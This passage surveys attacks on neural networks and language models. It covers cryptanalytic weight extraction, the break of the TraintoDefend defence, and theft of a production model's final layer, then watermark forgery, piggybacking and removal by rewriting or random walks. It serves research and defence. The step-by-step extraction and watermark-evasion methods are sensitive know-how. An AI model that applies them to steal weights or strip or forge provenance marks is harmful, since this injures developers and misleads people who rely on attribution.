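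*Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does the same for image classifiers like LeNet-5, using either numerical outputs or labels. Each neuron in a filter layer takes input from only a small patch of the image, so its recovered weights are zero everywhere else. The size and spacing of these patches reveal the layout of the layer. Liu and colleagues report that they exactly recovered every architecture they tested, with only a few additional queries. A developer therefore shouldn't rely on keeping the architecture secret to protect a small network.

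The assumption of unrestricted inputs has barely changed. The label-only attack by Ito and colleagues still submits arbitrary real numbers and relies on high-precision arithmetic. A service that accepts only ordinary image files, whose pixels usually take one of 256 values per colour, doesn't allow such inputs. The published success rates therefore don't apply to it directly, though it might still be vulnerable.

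### Is extraction from labels really polynomial?

In 2025, Carlini, Shamir and three co-authors claimed that a network can be extracted from its labels alone in time polynomial in the number of neurons and layers. The running time of a polynomial attack grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size, such as its cube, while that of an exponential attack might double with each additional layer.

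Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, object that this assumes the attacker can find a switching point for every neuron with a reasonable number of queries. In experiments on trained networks, they found neurons that stayed active, or inactive, under many queries. As networks got deeper, making some of these neurons switch took exponentially many queries. The attacker can ignore a neuron that is always inactive, because it outputs 0, but one that is always active influences every later layer, and ignoring it causes errors that stop the attack. If an active neuron never switches on any input, no number of queries reveals its own weights.

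Their remedy, cross-layer extraction, works because an always-active neuron adds no bend to the function the network computes. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, and a neuron computes ReLU(x + 100), which is always x + 100. If the next neuron computes ReLU(3 × (x + 100) − 302), this equals ReLU(3x − 2). The attacker can recover 3x − 2 from the second neuron's switching point without learning the 100. The copy gives the same outputs as the original as long as the first neuron stays active. The objection therefore counts much more against exact recovery than against functional equivalence.

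Later papers also found a problem with sign recovery. The 2025 method follows the label boundary in both directions from a bend and checks in which direction another neuron switches sooner. In *Normal Alignment*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that this is barely better than guessing in deep layers. They tested it on a network with eight hidden layers of 64 neurons, trained on small photographs. Even combined with a second method, it got only 469 of 512 signs right, and correcting the rest could take 2⁵² guesses. For an MNIST network, correcting the wrong signs could take 2⁸² guesses.

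Tang and colleagues instead compare the boundary on the two sides of each bend. The neuron affects the boundary's direction only on the side where it is active, which leaves a statistical trace. On its own, this method left errors that could take 2¹⁵ guesses to correct in the first network and 2²⁹ in the MNIST network. Combined with the same second method as before, it recovered all 512 signs in the first network and all 320 in the MNIST network. But Tang and colleagues assumed that the attacker already knew the earlier layers and the unsigned weights. For the larger network, they also calculated the boundary directions from the model's weights, so its query count is an estimate. The label-only attack by Ito and colleagues uses a similar comparison and got 506 of 510 signs right in an MNIST network with wider layers.

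The original claim that a model can be recovered in polynomial time was too strong, because the attack depended on switching points that can be exponentially hard to find and on a sign method that fails in deep layers. Researchers have worked around both problems on the networks they tested, but recovering every sign in two networks doesn't prove that their polynomial-time method will always succeed. Whether an attack is polynomial is also of limited importance to a developer, because a polynomial attack can still need billions of queries, while an exponential one can be practical against a shallow network.

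### TraintoDefend

In *Train to Defend*, Kurian and Aysu (2025) proposed TraintoDefend, which they call the first defence against these attacks. During training, the developer penalises differences between the weights of neurons in the same layer. Similar neurons should then switch at the same time, so the attacker measures a mixture of several neurons instead of one. The defence doesn't slow the model down, and accuracy changed by less than 1%.

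An attacker can recover the correct weight ratio from a mixture of two neurons with identical weights, although Kurian and Aysu use this case to explain the defence and conclude that the recovered ratio is wrong. If both neurons have weights 3 and 1, and the next layer multiplies their outputs by 2 and 5, the slope changes by 7 × 3 = 21 in one direction and by 7 × 1 = 7 in the other, which is still 3 to 1. The attacker can treat the two as one neuron. The defence can therefore work only if the neurons are similar but not identical, and then they usually switch at slightly different points.

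In the tests, existing attacks extracted unprotected networks in 14 minutes to 4 hours but failed against protected ones even after days. In NC State's press release, *Researchers Unveil First-Ever Defense Against Cryptanalytic Attacks on AI* (2025), Kurian said, "We know this mechanism works," while Aysu expected that people would eventually find a way around it.

Wu, Liu and colleagues published an attack on the defence within about a year, in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026). They first checked whether neurons in protected networks really switch together. Using the defence's public code and models, they made between about 116,000 and 302,000 measurements on each of six MNIST networks. At the three smallest step sizes, no measurement made two first-layer neurons switch.

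The old attack had failed for a different reason. It measures each neuron at several points, then groups the measurements by neuron. For inputs with 784 pixels, it assigned two measurements to the same neuron if at least ten of their weight ratios agreed. When weights are similar, this often happens by chance, and one false match is enough to merge two groups. In the widest protected network, 50,074 false matches merged all 64 neurons into one group.

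Wu and colleagues changed only this rule. Their version, SimBreak, searches for a single scaling factor that makes all the weights in two measurements match, then checks that the factor also fits the biases. This raised recovery of the first layer's weights, up to scale and sign, from 0% to 100% in all six networks. The largest relative error was about 2⁻²².

The attack uses numerical outputs and was not used to extract whole networks. But the recommended version of TraintoDefend protects only the first layer and relies on the attacker getting stuck there, so the result removes its main barrier. The original tests wrongly found the defence secure because the attacker had full access but used a fixed method. An adaptive attacker who knew the defence would have looked for the step where the attack failed, and here had to replace only one rule.

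### What this means for large language models

None of the extraction attacks above targets a language model, although Aysu notes in the NC State release that the attacks have so far worked only on neural networks and that many commercial systems, including ChatGPT, are neural networks. The 2020 attack covered about 100,000 weights, while the largest language models have up to a few trillion. Customers of a language model submit text, which they can't change by a millionth, and usually receive text back. Many language models also use smooth functions in place of ReLU, so they have no sharp switching points. Researchers have begun to extend extraction to activation functions other than ReLU, but only in much smaller networks.

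In March 2024, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, by Carlini and a larger group, described another way to recover weights, which worked on the last layer of language models that OpenAI and Google sold access to. This layer turns a list of d internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. It is linear, so the attack doesn't need switching points. Suppose the model has one internal number, which the layer multiplies by 2, 1 and −1 to score three tokens. Every answer's scores are then a multiple of (2, 1, −1), such as (4, 2, −2), and one answer reveals the layer up to scale. With d internal numbers, the attacker collects more than d lists of scores. Only d of them are independent, so the attacker learns d, and also learns the layer up to an unknown mixing of the internal numbers.

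The services didn't return every token's score, but OpenAI's interface let customers raise any token's score and showed the probabilities of the top few tokens. An attacker could therefore raise each token into the top few in turn and see its probability. For less than $20, the researchers recovered the last layer of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, and learned that they used 1,024 and 2,048 internal numbers. They also found how many GPT-3.5 Turbo used and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. The attack can't recover the earlier layers in the same way, because they aren't linear.

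If a service returns only text, each token carries little information. Biswas and colleagues note that a label chosen from K options carries at most log₂ K bits, so a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17. A trillion weights at 16 bits each contain up to 16 trillion bits, so an attacker who could predict none of them would need about a trillion tokens to recover them all. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, that would cost $10 million, which some states and companies could afford. The main obstacle is that no known method comes close to using every bit of every answer.

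Making a similar copy takes far less information than recovering the weights, because the attacker can train an existing model on the answers. This is the more realistic threat to a language model, and weight encryption does nothing to prevent it. The developer can restrict which outputs customers see and how many questions they can ask. Wu and colleagues exclude rate limits, query filters and monitoring from their setting, so their results don't show how well these defenses work. A limit per account also protects the model only if one attacker can't open many accounts.

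## Watermarks: the attacker's access and what counts as a break

A developer that can't stop customers from copying its model's answers may still want to recognise those answers later. A watermark lets it do so if the watermark survives an attacker who wants to change the text rather than learn a secret.

### The green-list method

A language model writes one token at a time, calculating a probability for every token in its vocabulary and drawing one at random according to those probabilities. In the green-list method, which Kirchenbauer and co-authors published in 2023, the generator uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then raises the scores of the green tokens by a fixed amount, so the model picks them more often. The split changes at every position and looks random to anyone without the key.

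The detector needs the key but not the model. It works out the lists again, counts the green tokens and compares the count with what chance would produce. Diaa, Petit and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units*, give the test for a text of n tokens, H of them green, when the green list holds a share γ of the vocabulary:

z = (H − γn) / √(nγ(1 − γ))

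Suppose a detector counts 130 green tokens in a 200-token text, where 100 would be expected without a watermark. Then z = 30 / 7.07 = 4.24. Fewer than one unwatermarked text in 50,000 would score this high.

An attacker who doesn't know the lists now replaces 100 tokens at random. About 65 of the 130 green tokens remain, and about 50 of the new tokens are green by chance. The expected green count is 115, so z falls to 2.12. About one unwatermarked text in 50 scores that high, so a detector that allows one false alarm in 1,000 would no longer flag the text.

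This calculation leaves out the effect of a change on neighbouring tokens. Each token helps determine the lists for the tokens after it, so replacing it changes those lists. If each list depends on one preceding token, a token keeps its mark only when both it and its predecessor survive, which happens for about a quarter of the tokens. The expected count is then 50 × 0.65 + 150 × 0.5 = 107.5, and z is only 1.06.

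The green-list method makes some tokens more common than the model would, but other methods leave each token's probability unchanged. In one of these, Gumbel-max, the key gives every candidate token a secret number r between 0 and 1, and the generator picks the token with the largest r^(1/p), where p is the model's probability for that token. For example, a token with p = 0.8 and r = 0.5 scores 0.42, so the generator picks a token with p = 0.2 and r = 0.9 over it, because that one scores 0.59. Over all possible secret numbers, the generator still picks the first token 80% of the time. But the tokens it picks tend to have high values of r, which the detector can check for. Google uses another method of this kind, SynthID-Text, in Gemini, and Diaa and colleagues report that Anthropic plans to use a version of it in future Claude models.

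### Four goals with different attackers

*Soundness* means that the detector doesn't flag text the model didn't write. The usual definition has no real attacker, because it covers only text written independently of the key. In *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models*, Song and Shahabi (2025) consider this too narrow, since few writers can now avoid all contact with watermarked models. The definition doesn't cover, for example, an essay by a student who has read a model's answer.

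A watermark is *undetectable* if no efficient attacker who can query the generator as often as they like can tell it from the same model without a watermark. Such a watermark therefore can't make the answers noticeably worse. The attacker has no access to the detector, because a single query to it would reveal whether the model is watermarked.

*Robustness* concerns an attacker who starts with watermarked text and wants the detector to miss the watermark. The definition has to limit how much the attacker can change the text, because anyone can evade a detector by deleting the text and writing something else. *Unforgeability* concerns an attacker who wants the detector to flag text that the model didn't write, for example to blame the developer for a defamatory claim.

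Proofs about robustness usually limit how many symbols the attacker may change. Experiments can measure whether the content survives the attack, and counting only those cases can greatly lower the success rate. Diaa and colleagues tested a watermark that marks the meaning of short passages instead of individual tokens. An attacker with the detector and its secret key evaded detection with 85.4% of texts. Only 46.5% of those texts kept at least 90% of the original content by the researchers' measure, so the attack succeeded in 39.7% of cases. The best attack they tested without this access succeeded in 10.8%. Both success rates are for a detector that flags 5% of human texts, a far higher false-alarm rate than a school could accept.

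### Why a robust watermark can be forged

A robust detector must accept texts that differ a little from the model's output, but a small difference can reverse the meaning. Suppose an attacker changes five tokens in the 200-token text, replacing one person's name with another's and "innocent" with "guilty". Even if each change also spoils the next token's mark, the expected z falls only from 4.24 to 4.03. The detector still attributes the text to the model, although the model did not generate the accusation. This attack, called piggybacking, requires no key, and it works better the more edits the watermark can survive.

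An attacker who learns the key of a green-list watermark can also forge the watermark by writing new text that favours green tokens. Digital signatures can prevent this. In a scheme that Song and Shahabi describe, the generator signs each block of output with a private key and hides the signature in the next block. The detector holds only public keys, so an attacker who copies the detector can't sign a new block. But changing a single bit of a signed block invalidates its signature, which makes the watermark easy to remove. Song and Shahabi conjecture that a signature could tolerate mild edits, but they don't construct one.

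### Levels of access

The attacker's access can be put in order, with each level including the ones above it.

| Access | What the attacker can newly do |
|---|---|
| Marked text only | Paraphrase or edit without feedback |
| Queries to the generator | Collect answers to chosen prompts and look for patterns |
| Yes/no answers from the detector | Check whether a change has worked |
| The detector's code | Calculate how each token affects the result, without a query limit |
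| The secret key | Do anything the developer can do, including marking new text |

In the green-list method, the last two levels are the same because the detector contains the secret key. They differ in the signature scheme, where the signing key stays with the generator.

*Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attack's success can depend heavily on queries to the generator. Attackers who had collected many marked answers could forge most texts when the mark at each position depended on the two preceding tokens, but at most 3% when it depended on three. Using more preceding tokens makes the pattern harder to learn, but it also means that each edit damages the marks of more tokens.

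Papers also use the same name for different levels of access. Diaa and colleagues call an attacker "no-box" if it has one marked text and can't query the generator, whereas Milis and colleagues use the term for any attacker without a detector, including one who has collected thousands of answers. A watermark can resist one of these attackers and fail against the other.

### The random-oracle step in an undetectable watermark

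Gumbel-max preserves the model's probabilities for a single answer, but it picks the same token whenever the preceding text and the key are the same. An attacker who repeats a question can notice that the answers don't vary as they should.

Christ, Gunn and Zamir designed a watermark in 2023 that avoids this repetition. The generator writes the opening of each answer with ordinary randomness, until the opening is so unpredictable that it will almost certainly never recur. It then draws each later token using a pseudorandom number computed from the opening, the secret key and the token's position. A detector with the key tries different stretches of a text as the opening and checks whether the later tokens fit the resulting numbers.

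The argument for undetectability is simplest if the function is a random oracle, which returns a fresh random number for each new input. A billion answers contain about 2⁵⁹ pairs, so if no opening has a probability above 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the chance that any two answers share an opening is at most about 2⁻⁴¹. If none do, every input is new and every number is fresh. The attacker can get the same numbers from the oracle only by guessing the key. The watermarked answers therefore look exactly like ordinary ones unless two share an opening or the attacker guesses the key, and both are very unlikely.

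In practice, a keyed pseudorandom function can replace the oracle, because no efficient attacker without the key can tell it from a random function. The argument no longer holds if the attacker obtains the key.

It also doesn't cover robustness. Changing one word in the opening changes every number the detector calculates from that opening. The scheme guarantees detection only if a sufficiently unpredictable stretch of the answer survives word for word.

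### Fixed edits and adaptive users

Early definitions of robustness covered a single prompt and answer. Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach (2024), in *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*, point out that even harmless users ask several questions, adjust each prompt based on earlier answers, and combine the results. The older definitions don't guarantee that the detector will recognise text produced this way.

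*Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (Alrabiah, Ananth and colleagues, 2024) retells an example from Cohen and colleagues which shows that a watermark can have one kind of robustness without the other. A designer takes a robust watermark and adds a rule that the model answers without it whenever the prompt is watermarked. The watermark remains robust against an attacker who chooses the edits before seeing any marked text, because that attacker can't produce a marked prompt. But a user can get unmarked text in two queries, without editing anything, by pasting the first answer in as the second prompt.

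Cohen and colleagues instead let the user hold a whole conversation and build a text from any part of it. The detector must flag any text that approximates enough blocks of the model's output. The designer has to specify what a block is, how close an approximation must be, and how many blocks are enough. Cohen and colleagues prove that the watermark by Christ, Gunn and Zamir meets a version of this definition, though Alrabiah and colleagues note that the proof covers only a very low rate of errors. In an earlier version of their paper, Cohen and colleagues also claimed that, for certain schemes, robustness against fixed edits always implies robustness against adaptive users. They have since corrected this claim.

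### Pseudorandom codes

Christ and Gunn introduced pseudorandom codes in 2024 for watermarks that must be both undetectable and robust to many changes. The hidden pattern in such a watermark is a string of bits, called a codeword, that nobody can efficiently tell from a random string without the key. Someone with the key can still recognise the codeword after an attacker has changed many of its bits.

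To put a codeword into a text, the generator treats the text as bits and lets each codeword bit influence one of them. Suppose the model gives the next bit a 70% chance of being 1. The generator always writes 1 if the codeword bit is 1, and writes 1 with 40% probability if it is 0. Codeword bits look like fair coin flips, so the overall chance of a 1 is still (100% + 40%) / 2 = 70%. The written bit matches the codeword bit 80% of the time.

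If the model gives the next bit a 95% chance of being 1, that bit has only a 55% chance of matching the codeword. Predictable text therefore introduces errors into the codeword before an attacker changes anything. Alrabiah and colleagues prove that a slightly modified version of Christ and Gunn's code remains detectable after an adaptive attacker changes any fraction of the bits below one half. But a watermark built on the code tolerates fewer edits than that, because embedding the codeword in ordinary text already introduces some of the errors the code can handle.

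Christ and Gunn's code also has to balance robustness against secrecy. It hides small groups of positions whose bits usually contain an even number of 1s. In a simplified version, every group has three positions and always contains an even number of 1s. If an attacker flips each bit with a probability of 20%, a group stays even with probability ½ + ½ × 0.6³, or about 61%. The probability for a random string is 50%, so a detector can measure the difference by checking many groups. With groups of 20, the probability after the attack is 50.002%, which makes the pattern nearly invisible.

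Small groups of bits survive better, but an attacker can find them by trial and error. A codeword of 10,000 bits has about 167 billion possible groups of three, few enough for a computer to test. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (Christ, Golowich and colleagues, 2025) notes that one image watermark uses groups of three, so an attacker with enough marked images could recover its key this way. Larger groups slow the search, but all earlier codes were vulnerable to some search of this kind that was faster than hoped.

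Their own code avoids the known searches. It also tolerates insertions and deletions, which matter for text because adding one word shifts everything after it. They prove that it resists removal even by an attacker with unlimited computing power who holds the detection key. Song and Shahabi had described robustness against such attackers as an open problem.

The robustness proof needs no unproven assumption, but the claim that the codewords look random depends on a new conjecture. The guaranteed tolerance to edits may also be small. For text with an average unpredictability of α bits per token, the share of edits that the watermark is proved to survive shrinks roughly with α⁷, so halving α divides it by about 128. The guarantee doesn't cover forgery. Anyone who knows the key can produce codewords, so if the developer published it, anyone could watermark their own text unless the developer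 also added signatures.

### Comparing a watermark with an ideal one

Alrabiah and colleagues combine several goals into one definition, which compares a real pseudorandom code with an idealized version. In the idealized version, the encoder returns a truly random string each time and records it, and the decoder accepts a string only if it is close enough to a recorded one. A pseudorandom code is ideal if no efficient attacker who can query both the encoder and the decoder can tell the real pair from the idealized pair.

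The definition covers soundness, because the ideal decoder never accepts a string that is far from every recorded one, and adaptive robustness, because it always accepts a string that is close to a recorded one. It also requires the encoder's outputs to look random. Alrabiah and colleagues show how to turn any adaptively robust code for one-bit messages into an ideal code. Their result concerns random strings, not language, and doesn't cover insertions and deletions or an attacker who has the decoder's key.

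Song and Shahabi's *ideal attribution mechanism*, published in December 2025, extends the comparison to language models. It keeps a ledger of every prompt and answer and uses a fixed rule to determine which texts to attribute to the developer. The rule has to exclude predictable text. Otherwise, someone could ask the model to copy a page of *The Hobbit* and make the developer appear to be the page's source.

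A real developer may not want to keep such a ledger, because it would contain private conversations. A watermark can replace the ledger if it is *faithful*, meaning that no efficient attacker who can query the generator and detector can find a text on which the detector and the ledger give different results. Robustness fails if the detector misses a text that the ledger attributes to the model, and soundness fails if the detector flags a text that the ledger doesn't. Defining soundness relative to the ledger makes it meaningful even for people who use the model every day.

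Song and Shahabi show that ideal pseudorandom codes give a faithful watermark for a model that outputs random bits. For general language models, the same construction is robust but not faithful. Suppose the code tolerates changes to 20% of the bits, and the designer reserves 5% for errors from embedding it in text. The ledger then attributes texts to the model if up to 15% of their bits have been changed. If an attacker asks the model for random bits, embedding causes no errors. The attacker can then change 17.5% of the bits, and the detector will flag the result even though the ledger doesn't attribute it to the model. The failure is mild, because most of the text did come from the model, but it means the detector doesn't exactly follow the stated rule.

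The larger gap is that the ledger's rules in these proofs measure how many bits differ, not whether the meaning has changed. If an attacker replaces a name in a marked text, the ledger still attributes the text to the developer, so piggybacking isn't a failure under this definition. Paraphrasing the whole text may change so many bits that the ledger no longer attributes it to the developer, and a detector that misses it is then counted as correct. A watermark could therefore match its ideal perfectly and still fail to prevent two of the most practical attacks.

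### Experiments with a public detector

Developers usually keep watermark detectors private because they expect attackers to use them to guide edits. Milis and colleagues measured how much access to a detector helps an attacker. They tested removal on 1,000 watermarked answers, averaging about 360 tokens, and forgery on 1,000 human-written answers. The detectors were set to a false-positive rate of one in 1,000. An attacker could rephrase the whole text with another model or change up to 10% of its words. With full access to the detector, the attacker saw a score for every token and used the scores to choose replacements.

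The table shows how often the attacks succeeded when the detector used the watermark's only key.

| Watermark and attack | No detector | Yes/no answers | Full access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max, removal by rephrasing | 70.4% | 81.4% | 99.9% |
| Gumbel-max, removal by word edits | 1.5% | 1.6% | 72.2% |
| Gumbel-max, forgery by rephrasing | 0.0% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Gumbel-max, forgery by word edits | 0.2% | 0.3% | 56.3% |
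| Green list, removal by rephrasing | 90.1% | 96.1% | 100.0% |
| Green list, removal by word edits | 8.6% | 10.7% | 15.9% |
| Green list, forgery by rephrasing | 0.4% | 1.1% | 78.6% |
| Green list, forgery by word edits | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.3% |

Full access is as dangerous as developers assume, because it makes forgery possible and lets an attacker remove a Gumbel-max watermark while leaving 90% of the words unchanged. Yes/no answers from a detector helped much less, since rephrasing already removed most watermarks without them. The attacker mainly used the answers to decide when to stop rephrasing, which kept the text slightly closer to the original.

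However, the attacker in these tests used yes/no answers only as a signal to stop. A more capable attacker could edit a text until it barely passes, then change one word at a time to see which changes reverse the answer. This would reveal which words carry the mark, much as attackers recover a network's weights from the boundary between two labels. Milis and colleagues didn't test this. An attacker could also submit unmarked texts until one passes by chance, which takes about 1,000 attempts at this false-alarm rate. The low figures for yes/no access therefore depend on a query limit.

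Milis and colleagues also propose a compromise with two keys. For each token, the generator picks one of the keys at random. The developer publishes a detector for one key and keeps the other key private. An attacker who uses the public detector changes the public score more than the private one, so the developer can check for an imbalance between the two scores. The table shows how often word edits removed the watermark and still passed the developer's private check.

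| Share of words edited | No detector | Full access to the public detector |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.3% | 18.2% |
| 10% | 6.7% | 32.4% |
| 20% | 26.9% | 2.9% |
| 40% | 77.0% | 0.6% |

Full access helps only when the attacker makes few edits, because larger changes create an obvious imbalance. This supports the researchers' claim that a public detector adds little to the risk of removal, but only for the two-key design with a private check, not for a detector that reveals every key. Removal was easy even without a detector. Rephrasing with a different open model succeeded 98.5% to 99.1% of the time, counting every text that evaded detection, whether or not its content survived.

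The private check is weaker against an adaptive attacker who knows about it and stops before the imbalance becomes too large. This attacker edited up to 20% of the words and forged a watermark that passed the private check in 44.7% of cases. The attack needs the detector's numerical scores, so a developer can hinder it by publishing only yes/no answers.

A teacher or journalist who uses the public detector doesn't see the result of the private check, even when it catches a forgery. When the attacker had full access and 20% of the words were edited, almost every forged text passed the public detector. Someone held responsible for such a text would need the developer to run the private check.

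## The argument that no strong watermark can exist

The attacks in the previous section break particular watermarks, but *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) argues that no design can resist every attack. It calls a watermark *strong* if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without making the output clearly worse, and proves that strong watermarks are impossible under certain assumptions. The proof applies even if the attacker knows neither the secret key nor the watermarking method.

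The theorem doesn't apply to *weak* watermarks, which only have to survive a stated set of changes, such as edits to a limited share of the words. Pseudorandom codes are weak in this sense, so their robustness proofs don't contradict the theorem.

The attacker also doesn't have to preserve the meaning of the text. A student who wants a good grade can hand in any essay that would get the same grade as the one the model wrote.

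### The premises

The attacker has a *quality oracle*, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a score between 0 and 1 without error. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues argue that judging a text is no harder than writing it, so an attacker could use the watermarked model itself to rate the text.

The attacker also has a *perturbation oracle*, which makes a small random change to a text. For example, it might blank out a few words and have a small language model fill the gap. The oracle may lower the text's quality most of the time, but for every text, its chance of preserving the quality must be above some fixed level.

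The last premise concerns a graph whose nodes are the acceptable responses to the prompt. A line joins two nodes if the perturbation oracle can turn one into the other in a single step. The attacker must be able to get from any node to any other without passing through a text below the required quality. The attacker's walk through the graph must also not return to its nodes at fixed intervals.

The attack is a random walk on this graph. The attacker requests a change, keeps it if the quality oracle rates the new text at least as highly as the original, and otherwise discards it and tries again. After enough steps, the attacker outputs the final text.

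### Why the walk forgets where it started

Suppose a prompt has only four acceptable responses, A, B, C and D, arranged in a ring. The secret key marks one at random, in this case A, so the model always writes A and the detector flags only A. At each step, the perturbation oracle leaves the response unchanged with probability 1/2 and replaces it with each of its two neighbours with probability 1/4.

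| Steps | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 25% | 12.5% | 25% |
| 3 | 31.3% | 25% | 18.8% | 25% |
| 7 | 25.4% | 25% | 24.6% | 25% |

After many steps, all four texts are almost equally likely, whatever the starting point. Only the starting point depended on the key, so the attacker's text now reveals almost nothing about the key. The detector flags the text about 25% of the time, as often as it would flag one of the four texts written independently by a person. A detector that flags one human text in 1,000 would flag about one attacked text in 1,000.

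The *mixing time* is the number of steps needed to bring the probabilities within a chosen distance of their final values, whatever the starting point. In the ring, the four differences add up to 0.8% after seven steps, so the mixing time for a distance of 1% is seven.

If the oracle never left the text unchanged, the walk would be at A or C after every even number of steps and at B or D after every odd number, so the probabilities would never settle. Without the lines from B to C and from D to A, the walk could only move between A and B and would end on the marked text half the time.

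Separate islands like these don't necessarily protect a watermark. With m islands, the detector flags a fully mixed walk with probability at most m times the false-alarm rate, because each island adds at most that rate to the total. In the example, the bound is 2 × 25% = 50%. A thousand islands would do little to protect a watermark with a false-alarm rate of one in a million, but a billion might.

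### What the walk costs

The number of attempts is roughly the mixing time divided by the chance that a change preserves quality. If half of all changes do, seven steps take about 14 attempts. For larger graphs, mathematicians use a bound of this form:

Mixing time ≤ constant × 1/(1 − g) × ln(1/(p × ε))

Here p is the final probability of the least likely text and ε is the chosen distance. The number g measures how slowly the influence of the starting point fades. In the ring, g is ½ because each step halves the remaining differences.

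Suppose a prompt has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ equally likely responses and ε is 1%. The logarithm is then about 700. Leaving out the constant, the bound is about 1,400 steps if g is ½, but 7 million if g is 0.9999. The number of possible texts therefore matters much less than whether the graph has bottlenecks. The theorem gives how much work the attack takes in terms of the mixing time, but it doesn't show that the mixing time is short for essays or news articles.

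In the simplest version of the theorem, the attack succeeds with a probability of about (1 − false-alarm rate)/2, which is 45% for a false-alarm rate of 10%. The probability is halved because this version only assumes that the graph is connected for texts of at least median quality. If the graph is also connected at lower quality levels, the probability of success can get close to 90%.

*Disappearing Ink* (2025) applies the argument to computer code, where an attacker can replace a program with an equivalent one. It proves that a random walk removes watermarks based on short sequences of tokens, provided that the watermark's pattern is distributed among equivalent programs in the same way as among all programs. The number of steps again grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

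### Why the attacker's model has to be weaker

An attacker whose own unmarked model writes as well as the watermarked one doesn't need this attack, because they can use their own model to write a new text. The theorem is therefore interesting only if the attacker's tools are weaker than the watermarked model.

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues tested this by watermarking news articles written by Llama-2-7B and using a smaller model, T5-XL, to replace short stretches of text. When T5-XL had to write 40 articles by itself, GPT-4 strongly preferred the watermarked version every time. But when T5-XL only suggested changes and other models checked the quality, the average z-score of the green-list watermark fell from 6.2 to 1.6, just below the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate. The scores for two other text watermarks also fell below that threshold.

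GPT-4 then compared the texts before and after the attack on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no preference. The scores averaged between −0.07 and −0.09, so by this measure the attack did little damage. However, the averages cover only texts whose watermark the attack had removed, and no people checked the scores.

The researchers expect better models to favour the attacker. In a thought experiment, a user asks for an essay that also meets an arbitrary numerical condition, chosen so that only one good essay is likely to satisfy it. A model that could follow this instruction would have no freedom left to add a watermark. They noted that models in November 2023 couldn't evaluate even simple conditions of this kind.

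### Testing the premises

Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, tested whether real random walks behave as the theorem assumes. They used Llama-3.1-70B to write 270 watermarked texts of about 500 words or more, including stories, essays and news articles. They tested three watermarks: the green-list method and two newer ones, SIR and Adaptive, which take the meaning of the preceding text into account. There were seven ways of changing a text, with different step limits:

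| Type of change | Maximum steps |
|---|---|
| Single words (two methods) | 1,000 |
| Six tokens at a time | 250 |
| One sentence at a time | 150 |
| Whole document (three methods) | 100 |

To test mixing, they took two responses to the same prompt and started a walk from one of them. A language model then had to identify which response the changed text came from. If the walk had mixed, the model could only have guessed. Llama-3.1-70B identified the origin correctly in 98.8% of the 4,555 tests, and two stronger models did so in the rest. In a harder version with 500 sentence changes and very specific prompts, the models again identified every origin. After 108 sentence changes, one essay on space exploration still discussed NASA's Artemis programme much as the original had.

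This is good evidence that the walks were far from mixed, but much weaker evidence that the watermarks survived, because a text can keep its topic and structure after losing most of its marked tokens. In the ring, the attacker has an unmarked text half the time after one step, long before the walk has mixed.

The researchers also doubt that the graph is connected. A writer turning *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* through small edits would probably have to pass through muddled mixtures of both. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues had argued that their premise should hold wherever watermarking is possible, because a watermark needs a similar variety of good responses. But watermarking requires only that many good responses exist, not that small edits connect them, because a model writes each response from scratch.

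To test the quality oracle, Harel-Canada and colleagues collected 795 human judgments of texts before and after up to 20 changes. The best automatic judge, a version of GPT-4o trained on such judgments, reached an F1 score of 77.4%, a measure that penalizes both wrong approvals and missed ones. GPT-4o was too expensive for long attacks, so the walks used a cheaper judge with an F1 score of about 70%. When that judge approved a change, people agreed only about two-thirds of the time.

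On average, the walks removed the watermark in 26.1% of cases. Ten volunteers reviewed up to 20 successes for each combination of watermark and method, and judged about 60% of them worse than the original. The success rate was 10.5% when only texts that had kept their quality were counted.

But a real attacker would use the most effective method. After human review, the best method against each watermark succeeded in 18% of cases for Adaptive, the most robust, and in 23% and 49% for the other two. The paper's tables disagree on which of those two figures belongs to the green-list method. Word edits succeeded in few cases after review, so including them lowers the average without making an attacker's task any harder.

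### Attacks that don't need a random walk

A random walk is only one way to remove a watermark. Diaa, Aremu and Lukas (2025), in *Optimizing Adaptive Attacks against Watermarks for Language Models*, train a model to remove the watermark in a single rewrite. Their attacker knows the watermarking method but has no access to the key, the detector or the developer's model. The attack has four steps:

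1. The attacker adds the same kind of watermark to texts from a small open model, using keys of their own.
2. The small model rewrites each text 16 times.
3. The attacker, who knows these keys, checks which rewrites escape detection and keep their quality.
4. The attacker trains the small model to prefer the successful rewrites.

All of this took less than seven hours on one graphics processor and cost under $10. The detector allowed a false-alarm rate of 1%. Against Llama-2-13B, the trained models evaded each of four watermarks at least 96.6% of the time. They also succeeded at least 94.3% of the time against watermarks they hadn't trained on, so keeping the method secret would not have helped much.

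The table shows results for texts from Llama-3.1-70B with the Gumbel-max watermark.

| Attack | Evasion rate |
|---|---|
| Swapping words or using synonyms | Below 20% |
| Rewriting with untrained Llama-2-7B | 61.8% |
| Rewriting with ChatGPT-3.5 | 86.1% |
| Rewriting with trained Qwen2.5-7B | 97.3% |

Harel-Canada and colleagues attacked the same 70-billion-weight model, so a weaker target doesn't explain the difference.

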